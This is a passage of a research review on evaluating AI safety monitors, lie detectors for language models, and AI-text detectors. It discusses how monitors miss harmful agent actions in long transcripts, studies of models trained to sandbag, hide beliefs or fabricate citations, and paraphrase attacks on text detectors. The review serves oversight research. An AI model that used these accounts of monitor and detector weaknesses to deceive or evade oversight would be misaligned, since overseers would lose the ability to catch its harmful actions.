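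The results in the paper's main text support a gap near zero between the scores that standard monitors give harmless and malicious transcripts beyond 30,000 tokens. It is therefore safer to conclude that the monitors stopped telling the two apart than that they reliably ranked them in the wrong order. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the monitors score harmless transcripts higher than malicious ones at these lengths.

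A monitor can have a gap of zero because it is paranoid and raises many false alarms, or because it misses nearly everything. Harmful and harmless transcripts might both score 4 in the first case and both score 1.5 in the second. Yang and colleagues prefer the gap to AUROC because AUROC does not capture paranoia, but the gap has the same weakness, since adding one point to every score leaves it unchanged. Reporting the two averages separately, or the share of harmless transcripts above a fixed score, would measure false alarms directly.

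### Why one study finds misses and the other false alarms

| | *Classifier Context Rot* | *Paranoid Monitors* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work | Coding | Payments based on emails |
| Added material | Real coding sessions | Inserted email and file searches |
| Longest transcripts | Over 800,000 tokens | Over 50,000 tokens |
| Monitors | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seven Claude models, versions 3.5 to 4.5 |
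| Monitor's answer | True or false | Suspicion from 1 to 5 |
| Main measure | Share of harmful actions missed | Difference between average scores |

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement, because the same loss of ability could produce either result. Martin and Roger set up their monitors to flag few clean transcripts and then counted misses, so any loss of ability was likely to appear as misses. Yang and colleagues set no threshold, so their monitors could give a harmless transcript a 3 or a 4 without triggering an alarm.

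The added material is probably the larger reason. Ordinary coding gives a monitor little cause for suspicion, but an agent that keeps searching emails and files unrelated to its task may look like it is snooping. The instructions in *Paranoid Monitors* make this more likely. Although they state that reading available information is never suspicious, the scoring guide lists "information gathering that serves no apparent purpose" as grounds for high suspicion.

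The make-up of the transcripts fits this explanation. For payments to the wrong address, inserted material makes up about 10% of the transcripts between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, and 47% of those between 30,000 and 40,000. So the amount of irrelevant searching jumps at the length where, according to the abstract, the scores reverse. The explanation is incomplete, because the gap also collapsed for the payments that together broke a limit, where inserted material never exceeded about 10%.

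Greater length can't explain the false alarms that Yang and colleagues report, since 50,000 tokens would be a short transcript in the other study. They used older models, which may be part of the reason, but neither study included the other's test, so nobody has separated the effect of the models from that of the task.

Yang and colleagues tried to restore the gap by dividing the work between two model calls. The first extracts the relevant facts into a short record, such as the payee the user named and the payee the agent paid, and the second scores only that record. For most violations, the gap then stayed above 1.5 in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. However, the first call was given separate instructions for each violation, specifying what to check, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour.

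Telling a monitor what to check can improve it a great deal, even on short texts. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) asked nine models to detect when a service had given a customer another customer's data, in cases where the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. The models were right 59% of the time on average, and 84% once the instructions told them to check the type. Some of the improvement in *Paranoid Monitors* may therefore come from the more specific instructions. An operator who doesn't know in advance which violation to look for would not get that part of the improvement.

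Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the transcripts under 40,000 tokens that involved the several payments, apparently because it interpreted the request as asking for help with money laundering. It refused 87% of those above 50,000 tokens. Testers should report refusals separately, because counting them as flags or passes would change the apparent effect of length.

### When the longest transcripts contain a different behaviour

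Comparing detection rates on labelled transcripts of different lengths can give a false result if some behaviours are more common in long transcripts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one behaviour and 30% of another, regardless of length. If the second behaviour makes up a larger share of the long transcripts, the monitor's overall detection rate will be lower on them, even though length has no effect on how well it detects either behaviour.

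| | Transcripts of the easy behaviour | Transcripts of the hard behaviour | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short transcripts | 80 | 20 | 78% |
| 100 long transcripts | 20 | 80 | 42% |

Detection falls by 36 points in this invented example even though length has no effect at all.

A small 2026 experiment on chunked monitoring checked for this problem. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a collection that the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2025) built and reviewed by hand. Of these, 293 were harmless and 260 showed some form of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the transcript's score.

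Reading in chunks caught about 93% of the deliberately incomplete solutions that the whole-transcript monitor had missed. It also caught 86% of the missed cases in which a model pretended to be weaker than it was, and 45% of the missed refusals. It raised no false alarms on 293 harmless transcripts, so the true false-alarm rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Neither method caught any of the 17 cases in which a model gave up early or the 53 in which a model had been told to reason about irrelevant parts of its task.

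Detection rates differed widely between behaviours even at the same length. In transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, the whole-transcript monitor caught roughly half of the refusals and almost none of the incomplete solutions. Both methods detected refusals more often as length increased, but showed no such trend for the other behaviours. Monitors could therefore appear to improve with length if a collection's longest transcripts were mostly refusals, or to get worse if they were mostly incomplete solutions.

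Studies that compare naturally long transcripts with short ones also have difficulty isolating the effect of length. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two agent runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. In *AgentProcessBench*, accuracy at finding an agent's first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of transcripts. Length may well have caused much of the drop in both studies, but longer tasks are also likely to be harder, with more places for an error to occur.

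### Padding the same transcript to several lengths

To run a paired test for length, a tester pads each harmful transcript with harmless material to make versions of, say, 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens. Each harmful behaviour then appears equally often at every length, so a change in detection can't come from a change in the mix of harmful behaviours.

The harmless version of each transcript needs the same padding, as in the Gemini study. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty runs made from them. The difference was zero for one model that could read only the user's request and the final reply, even though it caught 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault. These faults did not change the reply, so the model received the same text for the clean runs and must have flagged them just as often.

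The same subtraction, applied at each length to invented results, keeps misses and false alarms apart:

| | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 2% | 88 |
| Long, monitor A | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| Long, monitor B | 95% | 46% | 49 |

Monitors A and B have degraded equally by this measure, but A now misses half of the harmful transcripts, while B overwhelms reviewers with false alarms.

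Evaluations also need to report results for each monitor separately. Xu tested seven models on simulated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Each model was given two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them, which was all it needed to spot a data leak. The average score declined smoothly with length, but no single model followed that pattern. Two models lost up to 39 points and ended close to chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The two that failed had been nearly perfect on short sessions, so a short test would not have identified them.

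Padding changes a transcript's content as well as its length, as the email searches in *Paranoid Monitors* suggest. If a result holds with several kinds of harmless padding, length is the more likely cause. Chroma's *Context Rot* provides evidence from outside monitoring that length alone can hurt performance. It tested 18 language models on deliberately simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, although such models score almost perfectly when asked to find one planted fact in a long text.

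### How closely padding resembles real work

Transcripts as long as those in *Classifier Context Rot* occur in practice. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code reread about 126,000 tokens of earlier material at the median step, 467,000 at the 90th percentile and 918,000 at the 99th. Padding of 800,000 tokens is therefore at the long end for Claude Code and far above Codex's 99th percentile of 231,000.

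Most sessions are much shorter than these figures suggest, because long sessions contribute many more steps. The median session had one user request and 25 tool calls, while one session in a hundred had more than 1,400 tool calls. A detection rate averaged over sessions would mostly reflect short ones, even though a few very long sessions contain a large share of agents' actions.

When an agent approaches its context limit, the software replaces earlier material with a summary. This happened at least once in 4.5% of Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. A monitor that receives the full record may therefore have to read more at once than the agent ever did, while one that receives only the summary may miss a harmful step that the summary left out.

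Padding a transcript with harmless work imitates the length of a real long transcript better than its content, because the added work usually has nothing to do with the harmful action. In a real transcript, earlier steps may explain why an unusual command is legitimate or show that the user had forbidden it, and padding can't test whether a monitor uses such evidence. An abrupt change of subject where two transcripts meet might also draw the monitor's attention to the harmful part, in which case padding would underestimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Martin and Roger took their harmless coding work from one author's use of Claude Code, and they tested only actions confined to a short part of the transcript.

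*SWE-chat* (2026) would supply more kinds of work than one person does, with almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers may not be typical, since they chose to publish their sessions and were early users of the recording tool. A tester who has real long transcripts with known harmful actions can also make shorter versions by cutting the surrounding steps. The longest version is then entirely real, but a reviewer has to check that the cuts have not removed the evidence that the action was harmful.

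Companies already rely on constructed cases to test these monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI insert synthetic attacks into the systems that review their internal agents, and that the detection rates are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. It also recommends reporting how many of these attacks reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a reason to check constructed tests against real use. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole transcripts before restoring limited use.

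## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they were not trained on

Researchers train lie detectors for language models on lies they know how to provoke, such as false answers to trivia questions. Once deployed, a detector might have to catch a model that hides what it can do or misreports why it made a decision. To test whether it can, researchers leave some kinds of lie out of training entirely and score the detector on those.

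Labels are harder to check in these tests than in tests with typos or long transcripts. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the right label depends on what the model believes, which a transcript doesn't record. A detector can score low on a new kind of lie either because it failed or because the labels are wrong.

### Twelve settings in which models lie

Earlier lie detectors had transferred badly between kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned from lies that the model itself had not produced. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026) by having models produce their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of language models, using 12 settings that give a model a reason to lie.

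The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then put the model under pressure and asked again. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates using the correct answers, and the main experiments used GPT-5's labels. The table gives an example of each of five kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | Acting as a family's spokesperson, the model denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally |
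| Sandbagging | Told that a chess rating above 1,200 will lead to its deletion, the model picks a worse move than it can find |
| Unfaithful explanation | The model picks an answer because it has a star next to it, then justifies the choice on other grounds |
| Sycophancy | The model drops its own answer to agree with a user's wrong opinion |
| Roleplay | Acting as a drug company's media specialist, the model blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination |

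### Training on half of the lie types

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors. Each detector received a transcript and a question such as "Did you lie?", and answered with a single letter for yes or no. The training data covered half of the lie types, and the test covered both halves, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers.

| Detector | Lie types in the test | AUROC |
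|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before fine-tuning | Those used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | Those used in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | The other half | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | All | 0.98–0.99 |

More training did not close the detector's performance gap between familiar and new lie types. Fine-tuning helped little on new types, because the detector barely beat a version of Gemma that was only prompted.

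Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored far higher, at 0.98–0.99, without being trained for the task, but its score is not directly comparable. Each model judged its own lies, so Qwen and Gemma were tested on different transcripts. GPT-5 also set the labels by comparing transcripts with a written definition of lying, and some of the detectors' prompts contained similar definitions. Two large models that apply a similar definition to the same text may agree even when both are wrong about what the speaker believed. These problems cast doubt on Qwen's score but don't improve the fine-tuned detectors' results.

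Hopkins and colleagues also found that models of every size detected lies better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. The researchers suspect that a model playing a part stays in character when someone questions it directly.

### Which kinds of lie transferred

The average of 0.70–0.75 combines pairs of lie types that transferred well with pairs that hardly transferred at all.

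| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Other forms of sycophancy | Reasonable |
| Denying an ability in a task with ASCII text | Deliberately weak chess | Good |
| Factual lies | Roleplay | Failed |
| Other lie types | Sandbagging | Almost none |

Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. The ASCII and chess settings both involve a model claiming that it can't do something, and a detector can learn to recognise such claims without learning anything about lying. But detectors did not transfer between factual lies and roleplay lies, even though both came from the same benchmark, MASK.

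The difficulty of a held-out test therefore depends on which lie types the tester leaves out. Training on one form of sycophancy and testing on another is close to an in-distribution test. The behaviour changes much more if the tester leaves out every setting in which a model denies an ability. Differences inside the model may also contribute to the uneven pattern. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites earlier work which found that some types of deception are represented differently in a model's activations, while others overlap heavily.

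Adding more lie types to the training data did not improve results on new ones. Each added type can bring a new shortcut. Varying the writing style can still help, because each style comes with both honest and false answers, so style stops predicting the label.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers built three datasets on which a probe that relies on a likely shortcut will give wrong results. In one, the model is told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The false answer is in square brackets and the true answer is in round brackets, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer. All eight earlier probes they tested failed on at least one of the three datasets. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.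 However, the same researchers designed the probe and the tests, so it may still rely on a shortcut they did not think of.

### Lies that come from a prompt and lies that come from training

A model can lie because it is prompted to or because it learned to conceal something in training. Most lie-detection research uses prompted lies, which are easy to produce, but a developer worried about hidden goals needs to detect concealment learned in training.

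Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared the two at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide something, starting from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, or make up citations in answers about AI safety.

To check that these models believed what they were denying, Cooney and colleagues read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also gave some of the models tasks that required the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks for one Qwen version and 78% for the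 other. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

The prompted lies were false answers to trivia questions that the model could answer correctly. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, and ran four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- The Apollo probe, a design from the company Apollo Research, learns from the activations of a model that has been told to be honest or deceptive, and scores the answer itself.
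- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- A language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the chain of thought.

The table gives median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

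| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained-in lies, the Apollo probe ranked answers as well as the Did-You-Lie probe, with an AUROC of 0.75 for both, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Its failure is therefore partly due to the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies to everyday instructions. The probe also became worse at separating lies from honest answers, with its AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.75.

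This probe's designers had originally reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code did not set the threshold the way the designers had described, and the figure fell to 73% after they corrected it.

The trained-in lies differ from the prompted ones in subject as well as origin, because the trained models lie about their own behaviour rather than trivia. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same behaviour as in the models trained to keep a secret about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near chance on the prompted version too, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on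 the trained one. Outdated probe weights can't explain the result, because the team had refitted every probe to each trained model.

GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it read the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only transcripts in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. They acknowledge that this selection favours GPT-5.5 Pro. The result is weak evidence of how well it would detect lies by a model that doesn't write down what it is hiding.

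Training the Apollo probe on a broader set of deceptive instructions did not help either, as its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies went from 0.84 to 0.81. In a comparison of 31 models, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained-in lies, because the 13 models trained to lie are all the same size.

### Whether a labelled lie is a lie

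Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything contrary to what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the sentence without believing or disbelieving it. In either case the statement is false but not a lie, so a detector is correct not to flag it.

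*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons why an apparent example of strategic deception may not be one. A system deceives strategically when it tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

A model's apparent lie may be a reflex. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect planning to fool them. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, a tester has to change the situation, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and check whether the behaviour adapts. In cases of sycophancy, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model with little confidence in its answer may switch because of how the user framed the question, without intending to mislead.

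A model that gives a false answer on MASK may be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. MASK counts the agent's reply as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

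A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and an instruction to stop roleplaying almost always ended the roleplay in MASK. So when a model contradicts itself across two contexts, it may be playing a role or its belief may have changed. Hopkins and colleagues compare a neutral answer with one given under pressure, which assumes that the belief stays the same. They accept that this assumption may be wrong for roleplay.

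Hopkins and colleagues question whether unfaithful explanations always conceal something. A model that chose the starred answer may have no access to that fact when it explains itself, in which case it is making up a plausible reason.

von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false content whether or not the model is playing a character. The label becomes much easier to check, but a detector that correctly tracks the character's beliefs will get a low score. Many of the eight earlier probes did badly on the 15 characters in this test, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants to detect.

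### How wrong labels imitate a failure to generalise

A little arithmetic shows how much damage wrong labels can do. Take a test set in which half of the examples carry the label "lie". Let a be the share of these that are really honest, and b the share of the "honest" half that are really lies. A perfect lie detector then has

AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = 1 − (a + b)/2

The first term covers pairs where both labels are right, and the detector orders all of these correctly. If exactly one label is wrong, both examples are lies or both are honest, so the detector's ordering matches the labels half the time by chance. If both labels are wrong, its ordering never matches them.

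In a balanced set, (a + b)/2 equals the share of wrong labels. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels in the study by Hopkins and colleagues. If every change was a correction, a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of 0.75 on a balanced test with the old labels, which matches the fine-tuned detectors' best result on new lie types. A tester who trusted those labels would have concluded that a perfect detector did not generalise. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own, the review changed 46% of the labels, so a perfect detector would have had an AUROC of 0.54 under the same assumptions.

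The published results use the new labels, which are better but still imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the lie type, and the annotator checked at most ten examples of each type.

Random labelling errors can't explain the gap on their own, because they would also have lowered the score on familiar lie types. An AUROC of 0.95 on those types is possible only if no more than about 5% of the labels are randomly wrong. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a detector can learn them. If the labels count every switch to the user's opinion as a lie, including switches that were only guesses, a detector can do very well on sycophancy by learning to recognise agreement. It can then fail on factual lies, where agreement is irrelevant. This looks like a failure to generalise from one kind of lie to another, but it happens because the training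 labels tracked agreement instead of lying.

Testers can check for random label errors by training a second detector on the held-out lie type. If that detector reaches 0.95 with the same labels, the labels are consistent enough for a good detector to succeed, and low transfer must have another cause. Only a person who reads a sample of the disputed cases can find consistent label errors. Hopkins and colleagues consider their roleplay labels less certain, whereas the annotator and GPT-5 agreed on nine of ten sandbagging examples, so the failure on sandbagging is stronger evidence than the failure on roleplay.

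### What differs between the honest and the deceptive example

Two out-of-distribution test sets can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with pairs of examples that differ only in the system prompt, which describes the model as an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. The model states the same true fact in both. They then tested the probes on two datasets from other researchers.

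| Dataset | Examples | What differs between honest and deceptive | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs like those in training | – | The system prompt | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 54 | The system prompt | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | 742 | The model's answer | 0.706 |

In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples have the same answer word for word, and the situation described in the prompt determines whether it is honest or deceptive. Although the scenarios are new, a probe can still succeed by detecting traces of the prompt in the activations. It can't do this in Roleplaying, where both examples share the prompt and only the answers differ. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this difference explains the gap. Their explanation fits Kumar's finding, in the experiment on writing styles, that probes detected an instruction to lie whether or not the model obeyed.

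A tester who used only AI Liar would have reported near-perfect transfer to a new dataset. Model size may also matter, since Apollo Research's probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training data therefore do not prevent good transfer, at least in a larger model.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* whether choosing better directions in the activations could improve transfer in the 8B model. They trained a probe on Roleplaying and tested it on three other kinds of deception. AUROC was 0.874 when a model playing a stock trader had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on the trade, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

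Their method works in the following steps:

1. Find the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most.
2. For each component, collect the eight training examples that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest.
3. Have a language model describe the contrast between the two groups and rate how likely it is to carry over to other kinds of deception.
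4. Train the probe again using only the components with the top rating, 19 in this case.

This method uses no test data. To measure how much better a probe could do, Yoo and Skapars also ran a search that used labelled test examples to pick 8 to 15 components. The result is an upper bound that no developer could reach without such labels.

| Test set | All activations | Components chosen by rating | Upper bound | Share of the gap closed |
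|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The upper bound shows that the Roleplaying examples contained enough information to detect the other kinds of deception. The ordinary probe relied on directions that worked only for Roleplaying, and keeping just the components it weighted most did not improve transfer. Choosing components by description greatly improved detection on the insider-trading report but barely changed it on sandbagging. The fine-tuned Gemma detectors also transferred worst to sandbagging, so two very different methods failed on it. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training set.

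They also ran the label check described above. Probes trained on the test sets themselves had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so random label errors can't explain a result of 0.61.

### A contest with two sets of lies

Nineteen teams built lie detectors for models from three families in *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), Cadenza Labs' July contest. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, competed and described its month in the contest. Black-box detectors could use the conversation and query both the suspect model and a smaller trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect model's activations. The organisers supplied two validation sets, Iris and Notus, and several simple detectors to beat.

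| Detector | AUROC on Iris, across three models | AUROC on Notus, across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple LLM judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Simple activation probe | 0.48–0.95 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.34–0.85 | 0.50–0.71 |
| EleutherAI's black-box entry | 0.96–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 |

The simple judge did little better than chance on Notus, but it would have seemed to need little more work if it had been tested only on Iris. The activation probe's scores also varied widely between models on the same dataset, from 0.48 to 0.95.

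An AUROC of 0.34 means that the probe usually gave the honest answer the higher score. EleutherAI later tested five of its own linear probes on a wider range of deception, and each showed a reversal beyond what chance would explain on at least one dataset. Reversing the scores would help only if the operator knew in advance which situations cause the reversal. EleutherAI's final entry used just one linear probe, and only for transcripts with tool use in which the judge found no checkable claim.

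EleutherAI's method resembled fact-checking more than lie detection. Its judge first answered the user's question from its own knowledge, without reading the suspect's final reply. It then rewrote that reply as a list of plain claims and checked whether any of them was false. This catches lies about general knowledge, because language models know many of the same facts.

EleutherAI tested judges on 120 conversations in which the suspect always gives the same reply, that it doesn't know the answer. In half of them the suspect did know, as it had answered the question correctly five times out of five. The reply is identical in both halves, yet three judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Predicting whether the suspect knew the answer from whether a judge could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what the suspect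 knew.

Such a judge will do worse when the suspect knows something the judge doesn't, such as its own hidden goal or a fact too difficult for the smaller model. A test using only trivia won't reveal this, so tests should include lies about things only the suspect could know.

Near the top of the rankings, tiny differences on the two validation sets stopped being informative, so EleutherAI assembled 28 datasets with 6,168 examples, including secret-keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. A wide collection also has to cover the same types of lie for every model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie probes for four models on three held-out lie types, but it has data on all three only for Llama. It has data on one type for Gemma and on the other two for Mistral and Qwen. Averaging each model's available results would therefore compare Gemma with Qwen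 on different types of lie.

### Whether simple lies can stand in for strategic ones

Researchers have few strategic lies to train detectors on, but a detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues take this possibility seriously because methods that start from very simple data sometimes work surprisingly well. They give the example of a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, which can steer a model's behaviour reasonably well.

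There is some evidence that lie detectors transfer to new kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on roleplay lies also detected lies from a bluffing game, with a mean AUROC of 0.873 between models of the same family. The larger Llama model's result on Roleplaying also supports this. However, the bluffing game also instructs the model to deceive the user, so a probe that detects such instructions could score well. The insider-trading and sandbagging results suggest that transfer gets much weaker as the situations become less alike, and the results on trained-in lies were even worse.

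Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether lie detectors that do well on trivia also catch strategic deception, because the test would need confirmed examples of such deception. Good results on trivia are weak grounds for acting on an alarm when a developer might have to pause a product or start a costly investigation. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may provide clearer examples than models that only talk, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says and so give evidence of what it believes.

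Cooney and colleagues point out that labelling a hidden lie requires proving that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every labelled test set therefore contains only lies that someone could already detect. A detector's error rate may be much lower on these lies than on lies that leave no evidence of what the model believes.

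## AI-text detectors across domains, generators and rewriting

It is easier to label AI-written text than lies. A tester can generate the machine-written half of a test set and take the human half from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have therefore built tests with millions of examples that vary the topic, the generator and any later editing. Universities and publishers use the detectors to decide who broke a rule, so a false positive can mean a misconduct charge against someone who wrote every word. (Generated images, audio and video are the subject of "Deepfake detectors on material collected from the internet".)

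### How detectors recognise machine-written text

Developers usually build a trained classifier by fine-tuning a small language model, such as RoBERTa, on labelled human and machine-written texts. The classifier can then learn shortcuts, such as using topic or format to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, trains on AI texts that closely match its human examples, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). This makes those shortcuts less useful.

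A statistical detector needs examples only to set its threshold. It runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each token was, usually as perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

A perplexity of 4 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices between four equally likely tokens. Language models tend to write predictable text, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote it. Binoculars, one of the best free detectors, divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how much the predictions of two related models differ on that text. This corrects for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

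A detector that looks only for predictable text, meaning text with low perplexity, would rate the output of MPT-30B, an older open model, as more human than human writing. In the benchmark described next, average perplexity, measured with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, is 9.1 for human texts, 3.4 for ChatGPT texts and 14.0 for MPT-30B texts.

### RAID and its crossed design

By 2024, many developers claimed that their detectors were 99% accurate, mostly based on test data they had generated themselves. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a shared benchmark with over 6 million generated texts. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains (paper abstracts, book summaries, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia) and had 11 language models write a text for each document's title.

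The models used up to four decoding strategies, or ways of choosing the next token. They either took the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or drew one at random according to the probabilities, with or without a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Dugan and colleagues then altered each text in 11 ways, including misspellings, synonyms and paraphrase. They call these alterations attacks and chose ones that need no access to the detector, so RAID does not cover the adaptive attackers discussed in "Misuse probes for Gemini and the conditions of live traffic".

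Every generator wrote in every domain, so a reader can compare generators within one domain, or compare domains with the generator held fixed. The table shows the share of AI texts that each of three detectors caught.

| Detector | News by GPT-2 | News by ChatGPT | News by Mistral | Reviews by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 99.6% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 28.0% | 100% | 19.0% | 99.5% |
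| RADAR (trained against a paraphraser) | 81.0% | 99.9% | 66.3% | 0.4% |

GPTZero's failures depend on the generator, since it caught ChatGPT's news and reviews but little of Mistral's news. RADAR's worst failure depends on the domain. It caught nearly all of ChatGPT's news but almost none of its reviews, and it caught at most 22% of reviews by any of the four generators for which Dugan and colleagues show results. A benchmark with ChatGPT text only in reviews and Mistral text only in news would have made RADAR's problem with reviews look like a problem with ChatGPT.

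RAID does not test every model with every decoding setting, because the closed models offered no repetition penalty. This matters when comparing open models with closed ones, since the penalty alone lowered detection by up to 38 points. On news, Binoculars detected every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and the penalty.

### Why RAID fixed the false positive rate

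RAID has about 34 unaltered AI texts for every human one, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 97% of the time. Detectors also have different default thresholds, and one can catch more AI text than another by flagging more human text too. Dugan and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts and compared how much AI text it caught. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not be set to flag less than 16.9% of the human texts.

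A false-positive rate of 5% makes comparisons fair but is far too high for most real uses. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays at that rate would wrongly flag 500. Later tests have used 1% or less, so their detection rates can't be compared directly with RAID's.

### Training on the known domains and generators

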